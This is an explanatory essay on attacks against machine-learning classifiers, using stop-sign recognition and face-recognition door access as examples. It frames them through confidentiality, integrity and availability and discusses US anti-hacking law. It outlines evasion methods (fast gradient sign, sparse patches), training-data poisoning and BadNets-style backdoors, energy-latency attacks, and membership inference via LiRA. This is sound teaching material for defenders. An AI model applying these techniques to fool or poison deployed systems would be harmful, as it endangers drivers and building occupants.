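# Integrity and Confidentiality Attacks on Machine Learning Systems: Biometric Access Control and Stop-Sign Recognition

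## Security properties and how classifiers decide

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such systems now operate in places where a mistake has physical consequences, and where somebody may want the mistake to happen. For example, face-recognition software that controls a door compares the person at the camera with the employees on file, and it might unlock the door for a stranger. The software in a car that brakes according to what its cameras pick up might miss a stop sign, so that the car drives through the junction without stopping.

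Either failure could be accidental or deliberate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes among the well-known cases models that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs and models that misidentified people wearing glasses. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, though. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, notes that essentially all the sophisticated attacks on specific models were carried out by academics to show feasibility, not by criminals. Another sort of attacker might try to steal the stored face data or a copy of the model instead of getting through the door. Computer security has had separate names for these harms for half a century.

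### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes three categories of security violation that specialists already found useful. In an unauthorized release of information, someone reads information they should not, or infers it from patterns of use without reading anything. Running a proprietary program without permission also counts. In an unauthorized modification, someone changes stored information, even if they cannot see what they changed. In a denial of use, someone keeps legitimate users from the information or the machine, for example by firing a bullet into the computer or crashing the system.

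In these definitions, Saltzer and Schroeder use "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, regardless of what the software permits. A violation can therefore occur without a stolen password or a broken lock, and the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish privacy from security. Privacy is the ability of a person or organization to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released, and security mechanisms are among the means of achieving it.

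US federal law covers the same ground from the other side, as three properties to preserve. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199, takes its definitions from a statute of 2002:

- Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access to information and on its disclosure. Its loss is unauthorized disclosure.
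- Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It includes authenticity and non-repudiation, which means that the person who sent or signed something cannot later deny it. Its loss is unauthorized modification or destruction.
- Availability means timely and reliable access to information and use of it. Its loss is a disruption of that access or use.

The standard is still in use. In a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that organizations have already rated their AI systems under the standard.

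"Integrity" has the least settled meaning of the three words. NIST's *integrity* entry in its online glossary lists more than twenty definitions, most of which concern data that nobody has altered without authority. A few are broader. In satellite navigation and similar services, integrity is a measure of how far users can trust the information they receive to be correct. A separate entry, NIST's *system integrity*, describes a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation. A door's access-control system could therefore have intact records and still fail to do its job.

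### Naming the asset

These properties apply to particular assets, the things somebody wants to protect, rather than to a system as a whole. One system can hold assets with very different needs. Under FIPS 199, an organization rates the harm that would follow from losing each property for each type of information it holds. The rating is low for a limited effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one.

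In one of the standard's worked examples, a power plant uses a control system to distribute electricity to a large military installation. Its managers rate the live sensor data high for integrity and availability. Confidentiality does not apply to this data because disclosing it would do no harm. Routine administrative information in the same system is rated low on all three properties. For each property, the system takes the highest rating given to any of its information, so it starts with low confidentiality, high integrity and high availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing how the system itself works could do harm that is not reflected in the ratings for either kind of data.

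The same exercise gives different results for the car and the door. A stop sign is public, so the confidentiality of its image hardly matters, but misreading it can kill someone, and FIPS 199 puts harm that involves loss of life in the high category. NIST's 2026 draft assumes a moderate rating, which suits its own examples, a predictor of machine failures and a screener of job applications, better than it would suit a car. The door system has more to keep secret because it stores a template for each employee, a numerical record of the face that the software compares with new images. Templates need both confidentiality and integrity, since anyone who can overwrite one can enrol as somebody else. The decision to unlock is also an asset, and the owner's main concern there is that it be correct.

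If analysts don't name the asset, they can classify the same event differently and both be right. The Carnegie Mellon chapter's confidentiality category, for instance, includes a biometric model that controls who can log into an account. That makes sense if the asset is the account's contents. If the asset is the login decision, the first failure is one of integrity, because the model made a wrong decision regardless of what the intruder reads afterwards.

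Machine learning adds to the assets that need protection. The same chapter applies all three properties to training data, models and their prompts, the inputs a model receives in use, and the usage records that a product sends back to its developers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project to which the 2026 draft belongs, likewise lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components with their own controls. FIPS 199 leaves a gap because it rates only information. A footnote acknowledges that running programs also need protection, but for simplicity the standard assumes that rating the information captures the worst case. That assumption fits trained models poorly, because a model's weights are stored information, but a person trying to fool the door camera attacks the running program without touching the weights.

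### From features to action

In both cases, the component that errs is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write such a model as a function $h_\theta(x)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers called features, which for a photograph may be the brightness values of its pixels. The parameters $\theta$ (the weights, in a neural network) are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are close to the correct answers on the training examples. For each class, the model usually returns an estimated probability that the input belongs to it.

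That probability is a score, and someone has to choose a threshold $t$ to turn it into a decision. The system attaches the label "stop sign" if the score for "stop sign" is at least $t$, and otherwise attaches no label. A different component then acts on the label by braking the car or releasing the door latch. Papernot and colleagues describe this as a pipeline in which sensors collect data, software turns the data into features, the model produces an output, and another system or a person interprets the output and acts. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, and a wrong label does harm only to the extent that the last step relies on it.

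Suppose a classifier scores ten camera images, of which five contain a stop sign and five do not. The scores are imaginary.

| Score | In the image | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | sign | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.88 | sign | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.74 | sign | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.67 | no sign | false positive | false positive | correct |
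| 0.61 | sign | correct | correct | false negative |
| 0.48 | no sign | false positive | correct | correct |
| 0.42 | sign | correct | false negative | false negative |
| 0.30 | no sign | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.17 | no sign | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.05 | no sign | correct | correct | correct |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes one error of each kind. The image that scores 0.67 has no stop sign in it (it might show a round red advertisement), so calling it a stop sign is a false positive. The image that scores 0.42 shows a real sign half hidden behind a tree, and missing it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches the missed sign but adds a second false positive. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false positives, but the classifier then misses two of the five signs.

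All three thresholds classify eight out of ten images correctly, and no other threshold does better, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The choice between them therefore depends on the harm each kind of error does, which depends on what the system does with the result. For the car, a false negative means entering a junction without stopping, and a false positive means braking unnecessarily with traffic behind. For the door, where a positive is a match with an employee's template, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative keeps an employee out. An owner who is more concerned about strangers will raise the threshold and accept that employees will be refused more often.

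The threshold also fixes how far an attacker has to move a score. To hide the sign at 0.95 he must take off more than 0.45 when the threshold is 0.5, but only a little over 0.25 when it is 0.7. To make the car find a sign in the image at 0.30 he must add 0.20 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. (These are distances in score. How much tape or paint it takes to cover them is another matter.)

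Test-set error rates are weak evidence of how a model will perform against an attacker of this sort. Papernot and colleagues trace this to what training optimizes. Training aims for a low expected loss, $r(h) = E_{x,y \sim D}[l_h(x,y)]$, where $l_h(x,y)$ measures how wrong the model is about input $x$ when the true label is $y$, and the average is over inputs drawn from some distribution $D$. Nobody knows $D$, so developers estimate the loss from samples. A model can do very well on that average and still be badly wrong about inputs that almost never occur, and an attacker can search for those inputs. The estimate also relies on the assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test images, which an attacker breaks by designing an input.

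### What a threat model contains

Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because the aim is to prevent every unauthorized use. To prove success, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody can do that, they state which attackers they mean to withstand. This statement, called a threat model, describes what the attacker wants, can do, and knows. Papernot and colleagues hold that the security of any system has meaning only relative to a threat model.

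Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers' goals using the classical security properties, with "privacy" meaning the confidentiality of models and data. Their list of capabilities is more specific to machine learning. An attacker may control some of the training data, with or without the ability to choose its labels. He may control the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs to the finished model. Or he may only be able to send queries to the model and read its answers. These differences matter because a defence usually addresses one capability. A stranger who wants to pass as a certain employee controls little besides his own appearance, so a camera that can detect masks is a sensible defence. The camera would not stop a contractor with the same goal who maintains the template database.

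An attacker's capabilities also depend on which stage he can access. In the training stage, developers feed labelled examples to an algorithm that sets the model's parameters, and then validate and test the result. In the deployment stage, the parameters stay fixed and the model makes predictions on new inputs. An attacker with access to training can change the model itself, while one with access only to deployment can just choose which inputs or queries to send it. In practice, the stages are harder to separate because many systems keep learning from the inputs they receive. NIST's 2026 draft adds a third stage, maintenance, in which an organization updates its model. In the draft's example, a job-application screener is updated after successful and unsuccessful interviews, so the applicants it screens supply some of its later training data.

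Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model architecture and the settings of the training process. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Papernot and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for any attack in which the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. Their definition would include much of what the NIST taxonomy calls gray-box, so the meaning of a reported success against a "white-box" model depends on what the attacker knew.

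Full knowledge is a strong assumption that researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case, but it can be realistic. Papernot and colleagues note that companies compress models and ship them on smartphones, where a determined owner may recover the internals by reverse engineering. A model on board a car could in principle be recovered the same way. An attacker who can copy the parameters but not change them still gains a great deal, because he can test attacks on the copy.

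The Carnegie Mellon chapter explains how an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who knows the model's internals can compute its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would move the score, and follow them to an input that crosses the threshold. If he doesn't know the internals but the model returns scores, he can alter the input slightly, keep the alterations that move the score in the right direction, and repeat. The search is harder if the model returns only labels, and harder still if the operator limits the number of queries. An attacker outside the office door gets about the least information possible, because he sees only whether the latch opens and each attempt requires somebody to stand in front of the camera.

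## Integrity and availability: forcing a wrong output

A stranger who gets the office door to unlock has made the system give an output that suits him instead of its owner. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car drives past it has done the same to the car. Researchers generally class both as attacks on integrity, but they define integrity differently, and they differ even more about availability.

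### Three definitions

An early taxonomy came out of work on intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and label each event as normal or as an intrusion. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines an integrity attack as one that makes the system classify intrusions as normal. These errors are false negatives, because "positive" in this field means malicious. The paper defines an availability attack as one that causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. For example, the system might reject so many legitimate connections that its administrators switch it off.

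*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) keeps the 2006 definition of integrity attacks but changes that of availability attacks. It starts from two goals of the defender, keeping attackers from reaching the system's assets (integrity) and keeping them from interfering with normal operation (availability). Integrity attacks still work through false negatives. Availability attacks now cause a denial of service, "usually" through false positives, as when a merchant gets a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic as an intrusion. The change affects how to classify an attack that makes a virus scanner miss nearly everything. Under the 2006 wording this is an attack on availability, because nobody can use such a scanner, but under the 2010 wording it is mainly an attack on integrity, because the viruses get through.

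Both versions assume that the classifier screens inputs and that one of its classes is hostile. A stop-sign recognizer doesn't fit this well. A missed sign is a false negative, but the sign is something the car should find, not a hostile input it should block. Papernot and colleagues avoid the problem by defining integrity and availability in terms of the model's outputs. They define an integrity attack as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing, and one of their examples is a car that accelerates because it has misread a traffic sign. An availability attack reduces the quality or speed of the outputs, or access to them, so that users no longer get anything meaningful.

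The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also includes the attacker's purpose in its definitions. An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that serve the adversary's objective. An availability breakdown is deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to the service, a definition close to the wording of FIPS 199. A sticker that someone puts on a stop sign to make a car mislabel it is therefore an attack, while snow that causes the same wrong label is an ordinary error because nobody put it there for that purpose.

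### Evasion as an optimization problem

The most direct way to force a wrong output is evasion, in which the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues trace research on evasion back to at least 2004, when researchers found adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples with gradient methods, one of them for deep neural networks that classify images.

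That group treated the search as a minimization problem. The attacker has an input $x$ that the model $h$ classifies correctly, and wants the label $l$ instead. He looks for the smallest change $r$ that produces it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in V$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. The norm $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $r$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Other attacks use different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one feature, which suits an attacker who wants a faint change spread over the whole image. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of features changed, which suits an attacker who can alter only a small area, but by any amount.

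Solving this exactly for a neural network is slow. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the search with a single step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

$J$ is the model's loss on input $x$ with true label $y$, and its gradient has one entry per feature. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker moves every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. He fixes the size of the change in advance and tries to do as much damage as he can with it, whereas in the minimization problem he looks for the smallest change that does a given amount of damage.

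A linear model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose that the score for "stop sign" is

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

and that the model reports a sign when the score is at least 0. There are 1,000 features, each between 0 and 1, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1. The attacker may change each feature by 0.02, which on a photograph would be hard to see. He lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. (The formula gives the same instructions, because the loss on a real sign rises as the score falls.) Each feature then takes $0.02 \times |w_i|$ off the score, and together they take off

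$$0.02 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 2.$$

If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, a sign with a score of 1 has a probability of 0.73. After the attack, its score is −1 and its probability is 0.27.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and a coin toss decides whether each feature rises or falls by 0.02, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical change in the score is then $0.02 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.06, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore classify grainy images accurately and still fail against an attacker who knows the signs of its weights. The gap widens with the number of features. With 10,000 features and weights of the same size, the attacker would need to change each feature by only 0.002 to move the score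 by 2.

The attacker could get the same result from a small patch. Twenty features with weights of size 0.1 also move the score by 2 if he can push each across its whole range, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The total change is still 20 units, but it is now concentrated in 2% of the input, where anyone can see it. Papernot and colleagues report a sparse attack of this kind on images of handwritten digits. It altered 4% of the features on average and produced the attacker's chosen label 97% of the time.

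Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient describes their behavior only close to $x$. Still, in an early test, also on handwritten digits, a nearly state-of-the-art model misclassified 89.4% of the images that the fast gradient sign method had altered. Papernot and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts of a network extrapolate too linearly when inputs lie far from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features which predict the label but mean nothing to a human viewer. Both could be true. Later methods correct for the curvature that a single step ignores by repeating the gradient step many times, bringing the input back within the permitted range after each step.

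An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradient can often use a substitute model instead. He trains the substitute for the same task, builds adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target, where many also succeed. Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring an image, with no sign of optimization. Gradient-based attacks are therefore more useful for showing how badly a model can fail than for predicting what an actual attacker will try first.

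### What the attacker asks for

Attackers may want different things from the output, and researchers usually separate four goals:

1. Lower confidence. The label stays correct but its score falls. This can be enough if it takes the score below a threshold, as with an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only when it is sure.
2. Any wrong label. The attacker wants the stop sign to be anything except a stop sign.
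3. A chosen label. The attacker wants the model to report a speed limit sign and doesn't mind what input he starts from.
4. A chosen label for a chosen input. The attacker wants this particular stop sign to count as a speed limit sign.

For a given input, the second goal is never harder than the fourth. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can choose the one that needs the smallest change to the input, while an attacker who wants a particular label may need a larger change. Success rates for the two goals are therefore not comparable. Even if an attacker cannot change a model's output from "stop" to "speed limit", they might still be able to change it to "yield". With only two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label.

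The third goal gives the attacker the most freedom because he can start from meaningless noise. A classifier with a fixed set of classes must assign every input to one of them, and researchers have found noise that models classify with high confidence. Papernot and colleagues consider the security consequences less important because a person would not put the noise in any class. That is reasonable when a person is looking, but at an unattended door, a pattern that matches an employee's template opens the latch even if it looks nothing like a face.

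The word "targeted" has two meanings, which are commonly confused. In the literature on evasion, a "targeted" attack tries to produce a particular label. Barreno and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it aims at a particular input, such as one spam message, and "indiscriminate" when any of a large class of inputs will do. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in Barreno's sense in its term "targeted poisoning".

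### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can also cause a wrong output by interfering with training. In such a poisoning attack, he inserts examples into the training data, alters existing examples or labels, or tampers with the parameters or the training code. Barreno and colleagues give an example that requires no break-in. A spammer plans a campaign with the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He knows that the filter retrains regularly on new mail, so he first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same nine words, so a filter that considers only which words occur can't tell them apart. Once it has learned that the harmless message is legitimate, it lets the spam through too.

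Systems that learn continuously are especially vulnerable to this. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack on an anomaly detector that averages recent observations and flags anything too far from the average. The attacker submits points just inside the permitted distance, always on the same side. If the detector averages its last 100 observations, each such point that replaces a typical one moves the average by about a hundredth of the permitted distance. The detector flags none of these points, but its boundary gradually moves until it includes the input the attacker wants accepted.

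How much data the attacker needs depends on what he wants. To ruin a model in general he needs a lot. In one experiment on classifiers with two classes, researchers degraded performance by flipping labels at random, but they had to flip about 40% of them. Choosing examples that the model classified with confidence brought the figure down to 30%. There is also a theoretical limit on the defender's side. If an attacker can alter a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples, no learning algorithm can achieve an error of $\epsilon$ unless

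$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, $\beta$ must therefore be at most $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. The bound applies to the worst case, so a random 9% of bad labels won't necessarily cause an error of 10%.

Changing the model's answer on a few selected inputs takes much less. If the attacker controls the labels, he can insert several copies of the target input with the wrong label, and the model will learn that label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the harder case in which he can't choose the labels. The attacker doesn't always need to be an insider to reach the data. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use to train models.

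A backdoor makes a model give an output the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues date the first such attack, BadNets, to 2017. Its creators added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image containing the patch to it. The attacker must therefore act twice, first to plant the association and later to show the trigger to the trained model. An attacker who trains the model for a client, or who has full access to its parameters, can build in the association directly without altering the training data.

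The trigger also makes a backdoor hard to find. General poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so standard accuracy measures reveal it. A backdoored model performs normally on test images because none of them contain the trigger, and it may pass every check its owner runs. Inspecting the training data is of limited help, because a patch that always appears with one label predicts that label just as a natural feature can. Vassilev and colleagues report one result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

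### The objection that nothing was altered

Poisoning fits the older definition of an integrity violation because someone has changed stored information without authority, but evasion fits less easily. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the car's code or the classifier's weights, and a checksum over them would still match. The camera also records what is in front of it. Papernot and colleagues say that attacks on a finished model do not tamper with it. FIPS 199 defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorized modification or destruction of information, and by that definition the car seems to have lost no integrity and merely to have a poor classifier.

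This is correct for the data stored in the car, but the decision to brake is a separate asset, and it can fail while the data stays intact. NIST's separate definition of system integrity covers the decision. Banks have long had the same problem. When a clerk pays out on a forged signature, the money goes to the wrong person, even though the ledger records the payment accurately and nobody has tampered with it.

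FIPS 199 gives the objection less support than it first seems to, because it includes authenticity in integrity. A stranger who passes as an employee has made the door accept a false identity, so the door case falls within even the narrower definition. A sticker on a real stop sign arguably does too, since the sign is itself information that the highway authority controls and the sticker modifies it without permission. That argument does not extend to projecting the image of a sign onto a wall, which alters no sign. Yet the car makes the same sort of mistake in both cases, so it would be odd if the two attacks violated different properties.

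If integrity covers the correctness of decisions, it becomes hard to distinguish from accuracy, and every ordinary error counts as a loss of integrity. The definition by Vassilev and colleagues limits this by requiring deliberate interference that serves an adversary, but it leaves open what counts as the right answer. For adversarial examples, the usual standard is human perception, meaning that people still recognize the original class while the model does not. By that standard, a vandal who destroys a sign by painting over all of it, so that human drivers miss it too, hasn't exploited any weakness in the classifier.

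On balance, forced misclassification belongs under integrity, as long as the analyst specifies whether the integrity of the model or of its output is at stake. This matters in practice because checksums and access controls protect the stored model but don't prevent a sticker on a stop sign from causing a misclassification.

### Whether tricking counts as hacking

A similar objection arises in law. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) ask whether the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers these attacks. The Act punishes people who access a protected computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. It also punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages such a computer without authorization. The Act defines damage as any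 impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, so whether it covers these attacks depends partly on how integrity and availability are defined.

Calo and colleagues test the law on a hypothetical case. An engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that a car accelerates instead of stopping. The founder takes his fleet off the road and then defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

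A prosecutor could argue that the founder caused a transmission of information from the sign to the car, and that this transmission endangered the public. Courts have read "transmission" broadly where safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch and emergency call centre counted as a transmission. If the founder had broken into the cars and altered their software to produce the same effect, the Act would almost certainly apply.

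The defence could argue that he bypassed no security measure and violated no terms of service, and that treating a small change in the visible world as a transmission of code is a stretch. It could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a man found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court agreed that the machine was a protected computer but did not hold him liable under the Act, because he had not circumvented anything. Calo and colleagues find both arguments strong and conclude that the answer is unclear.

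Calo and colleagues worry that it is difficult to draw a line between tricking a system and hacking it. A shoplifter who wears make-up so that a shop's cameras misidentify her has also fed false information to a classifier. Unlike the founder, who has no right to paint a stop sign, she has a right to paint her own face, but little in the wording of the Act depends on that difference. A ruling against the founder could therefore affect people who only want to avoid surveillance. It could also deter researchers from testing real systems, because the Act has no exception for research. A ruling in his favour could lead manufacturers to conclude that they have no duty to protect their products against tricks. Calo and colleagues therefore suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat inadequate resilience to known attacks as an unfair practice, without deciding whether tricking is hacking.

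The law has changed since then, though mostly on related questions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the part of the Act about exceeding authorized access. The founder's case would depend on the part about transmission and damage, which was not at issue there. But the Court remarked that the Act's notion of damage concerns technological harms such as the corruption of files, which would help the founder. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, which reduces the risk to researchers without changing the statute.

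### Where integrity meets availability

Barreno and colleagues' 2010 definitions associate false positives with availability, whereas Papernot and colleagues give false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity attack. The 2010 definitions therefore seem to put the office door in the wrong category, but the disagreement arises because "positive" means different things in different systems.

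| System | A positive means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | spam | good mail blocked | spam delivered |
| Office door | match with an employee | stranger admitted | employee refused |
| Car | stop sign present | braking without reason | driving through the junction |

A false positive in a spam filter blocks a legitimate sender, because the filter detects what to keep out. The door's system detects whom to let in, so its false positives admit intruders and its false negatives lock out legitimate users. The rule that Barreno and colleagues had in mind still holds if errors are classified by whether they let an attacker reach something or keep a legitimate user from it, rather than as false positives or false negatives.

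An attack on the car is harder to classify. An attacker who makes it detect a sign that isn't there has chosen its output, which is an attack on integrity by Papernot and colleagues' definition. But they also point out that visual inputs that force a vehicle to stop immediately could halt all the traffic on a highway, which they call a denial of service. Both descriptions are accurate, because the attack controls the classifier's output and also stops other drivers from using the road.

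The example helps explain why Papernot and colleagues call availability "ill defined" for a model in isolation, although they think integrity and privacy make sense for a model by itself. A trained model is a function. Its output for any input is either right or wrong, and one can ask whether an attacker forced it. The function has no users or deadlines. Those belong to the system around it, which includes cameras, processors and people at the door, so somebody can be refused service only at the level of that system. When researchers speak of attacking a model's availability, they usually mean making its outputs so unreliable that nobody can use the system.

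That makes the difference partly one of degree. An attacker who gets the door to refuse one employee on one morning has forced a single wrong decision. If the door refuses everyone for a week, it is unusable. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues allows for a case in between, a targeted availability attack that makes the system unusable for one person or one service, such as an employee whom the door never recognizes though it works for all her colleagues. None of the three definitions sets a number of errors at which an integrity attack becomes an availability attack, and it is hard to see how one could, since ten refusals a day would be trivial at an airport but intolerable at a small office.

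The same technique can be used to attack either integrity or availability. The NIST taxonomy lists clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can supply training examples but can't choose their labels, under both. For example, a malware classifier may be trained on files that anyone can submit to a shared database and that antivirus software labels. One attacker might add noise to his files so that the trained model does badly on everything, which is an availability attack. Another might craft files so that the model misclassifies only one particular file, which is an integrity attack. Both attackers have the same access, which is all that "clean-label" describes. Monitoring the model's accuracy would probably reveal the first attack but miss the second.

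Some attacks on availability work without causing a wrong label. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends a model inputs that take an unusual amount of time or energy to process. Vassilev and colleagues say that the attacker only needs to be able to submit queries, and that researchers have developed such attacks for neural networks in many vision and language tasks. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. If an attacker delays its sign recognition by half a second, the car may identify the stop sign correctly but too late to stop at the line, and a test that only checks whether labels are correct would record no error.

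## Confidentiality and privacy: extracting information

An attacker can learn something a model's owner meant to keep secret by sending ordinary queries, even if the model answers them correctly and on time. Training fits the model's parameters to its training data, and the parameters determine its answers, so the answers carry information about both the parameters and the data.

### What can leak

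Some attacks extract information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in it. Attribute inference uses the known part of a record to work out a sensitive field. Data reconstruction recovers a record's content. Property inference reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of people in it who have a certain illness. Other attacks target the model itself. Model extraction copies its parameters or its behaviour.

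Vassilev and colleagues point out that membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. Membership in the training data of an office's face recognizer reveals much less, perhaps only that the person once worked there. A stop-sign recognizer is trained mostly on pictures of public roads, so its owner probably has more to lose if someone copies its parameters than if someone learns which pictures it was trained on.

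Cryptographic methods can hide the data during training, but the finished model may still leak it, partly because neural networks memorize. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model must memorize some training labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. For example, if only one training image shows a rare sign, the model may have no general pattern to learn and have to memorize that image.

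### Privacy as a category

The 2006 taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues did not cover attacks that extract information, because it defined both of its violations by the classifier's errors. Huang, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy as a third violation. In a privacy violation, the adversary obtains information from the learner, compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Huang and colleagues call these violations "qualitatively different" from the other two and give them a separate section. A spam filter that reveals whose mail it learned from may still sort every message correctly, so counting its false positives and false negatives would not show the leak.

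Huang and colleagues' distinction between attacks that influence training and attacks that do not applies to the new category, privacy violations, as well as to the other two. An attacker can violate privacy by probing a finished classifier, or by supplying some of the training examples in a way that makes the model reveal others.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that general computer security would call this category confidentiality, but explain that researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" as the top-level term for both attacks on the confidentiality of a model and attacks that expose its training data. The NIST taxonomy therefore lists the theft of a company's model weights as a privacy compromise even if the weights reveal nothing about any person. Papernot and colleagues use both terms. They define confidentiality with respect to the model or its training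 data, and speak of privacy when exposing the data may harm its source, such as a patient. Their usage is clearer for a door system, because the owner has his own secrets and also holds his employees' secrets.

### Membership inference

The simplest attack works because training lowers a model's loss on the training examples. The attacker submits a record whose true label he knows and computes the loss from the probability the model returns for that label. If the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, he concludes that the record was in the training data. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.05, he would conclude that only the first record was in the training data.

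This attack makes mistakes because some records are easy. A face recognizer may be almost certain about a sharp frontal photograph whether or not it trained on it. Later attacks therefore ask how confident a model would have been without the record. *LiRA*, the likelihood ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, answers this by experiment:

1. The attacker trains a number of "shadow" models for the same task, some with the record in their training data and some without it.
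2. He asks each model about the record and converts its probability for the true label to a score, $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. He fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores of the rest.
4. He asks the target model about the record and compares how likely its score is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

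A large $\Lambda$ suggests that the record was in the training data. Suppose the target model gives two photographs the same score of 6, which is a probability of 0.998, so the simple attack would treat them alike. The first photograph shows a face in odd lighting. Shadow models that trained on it have a mean score of 6, the others have a mean of 3, and both standard deviations are 1, so $\Lambda = e^{4.5}$, or about 90. The second photograph is easy, and the means are 6.2 for shadow models that trained on it and 6.0 for the others. With the same standard deviations, $\Lambda$ is 0.98, and the attacker learns almost nothing from it.

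*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes LiRA as the state of the art when enough shadow models are available, but notes that the attacker must train many of them and know the target's architecture and training settings in detail.

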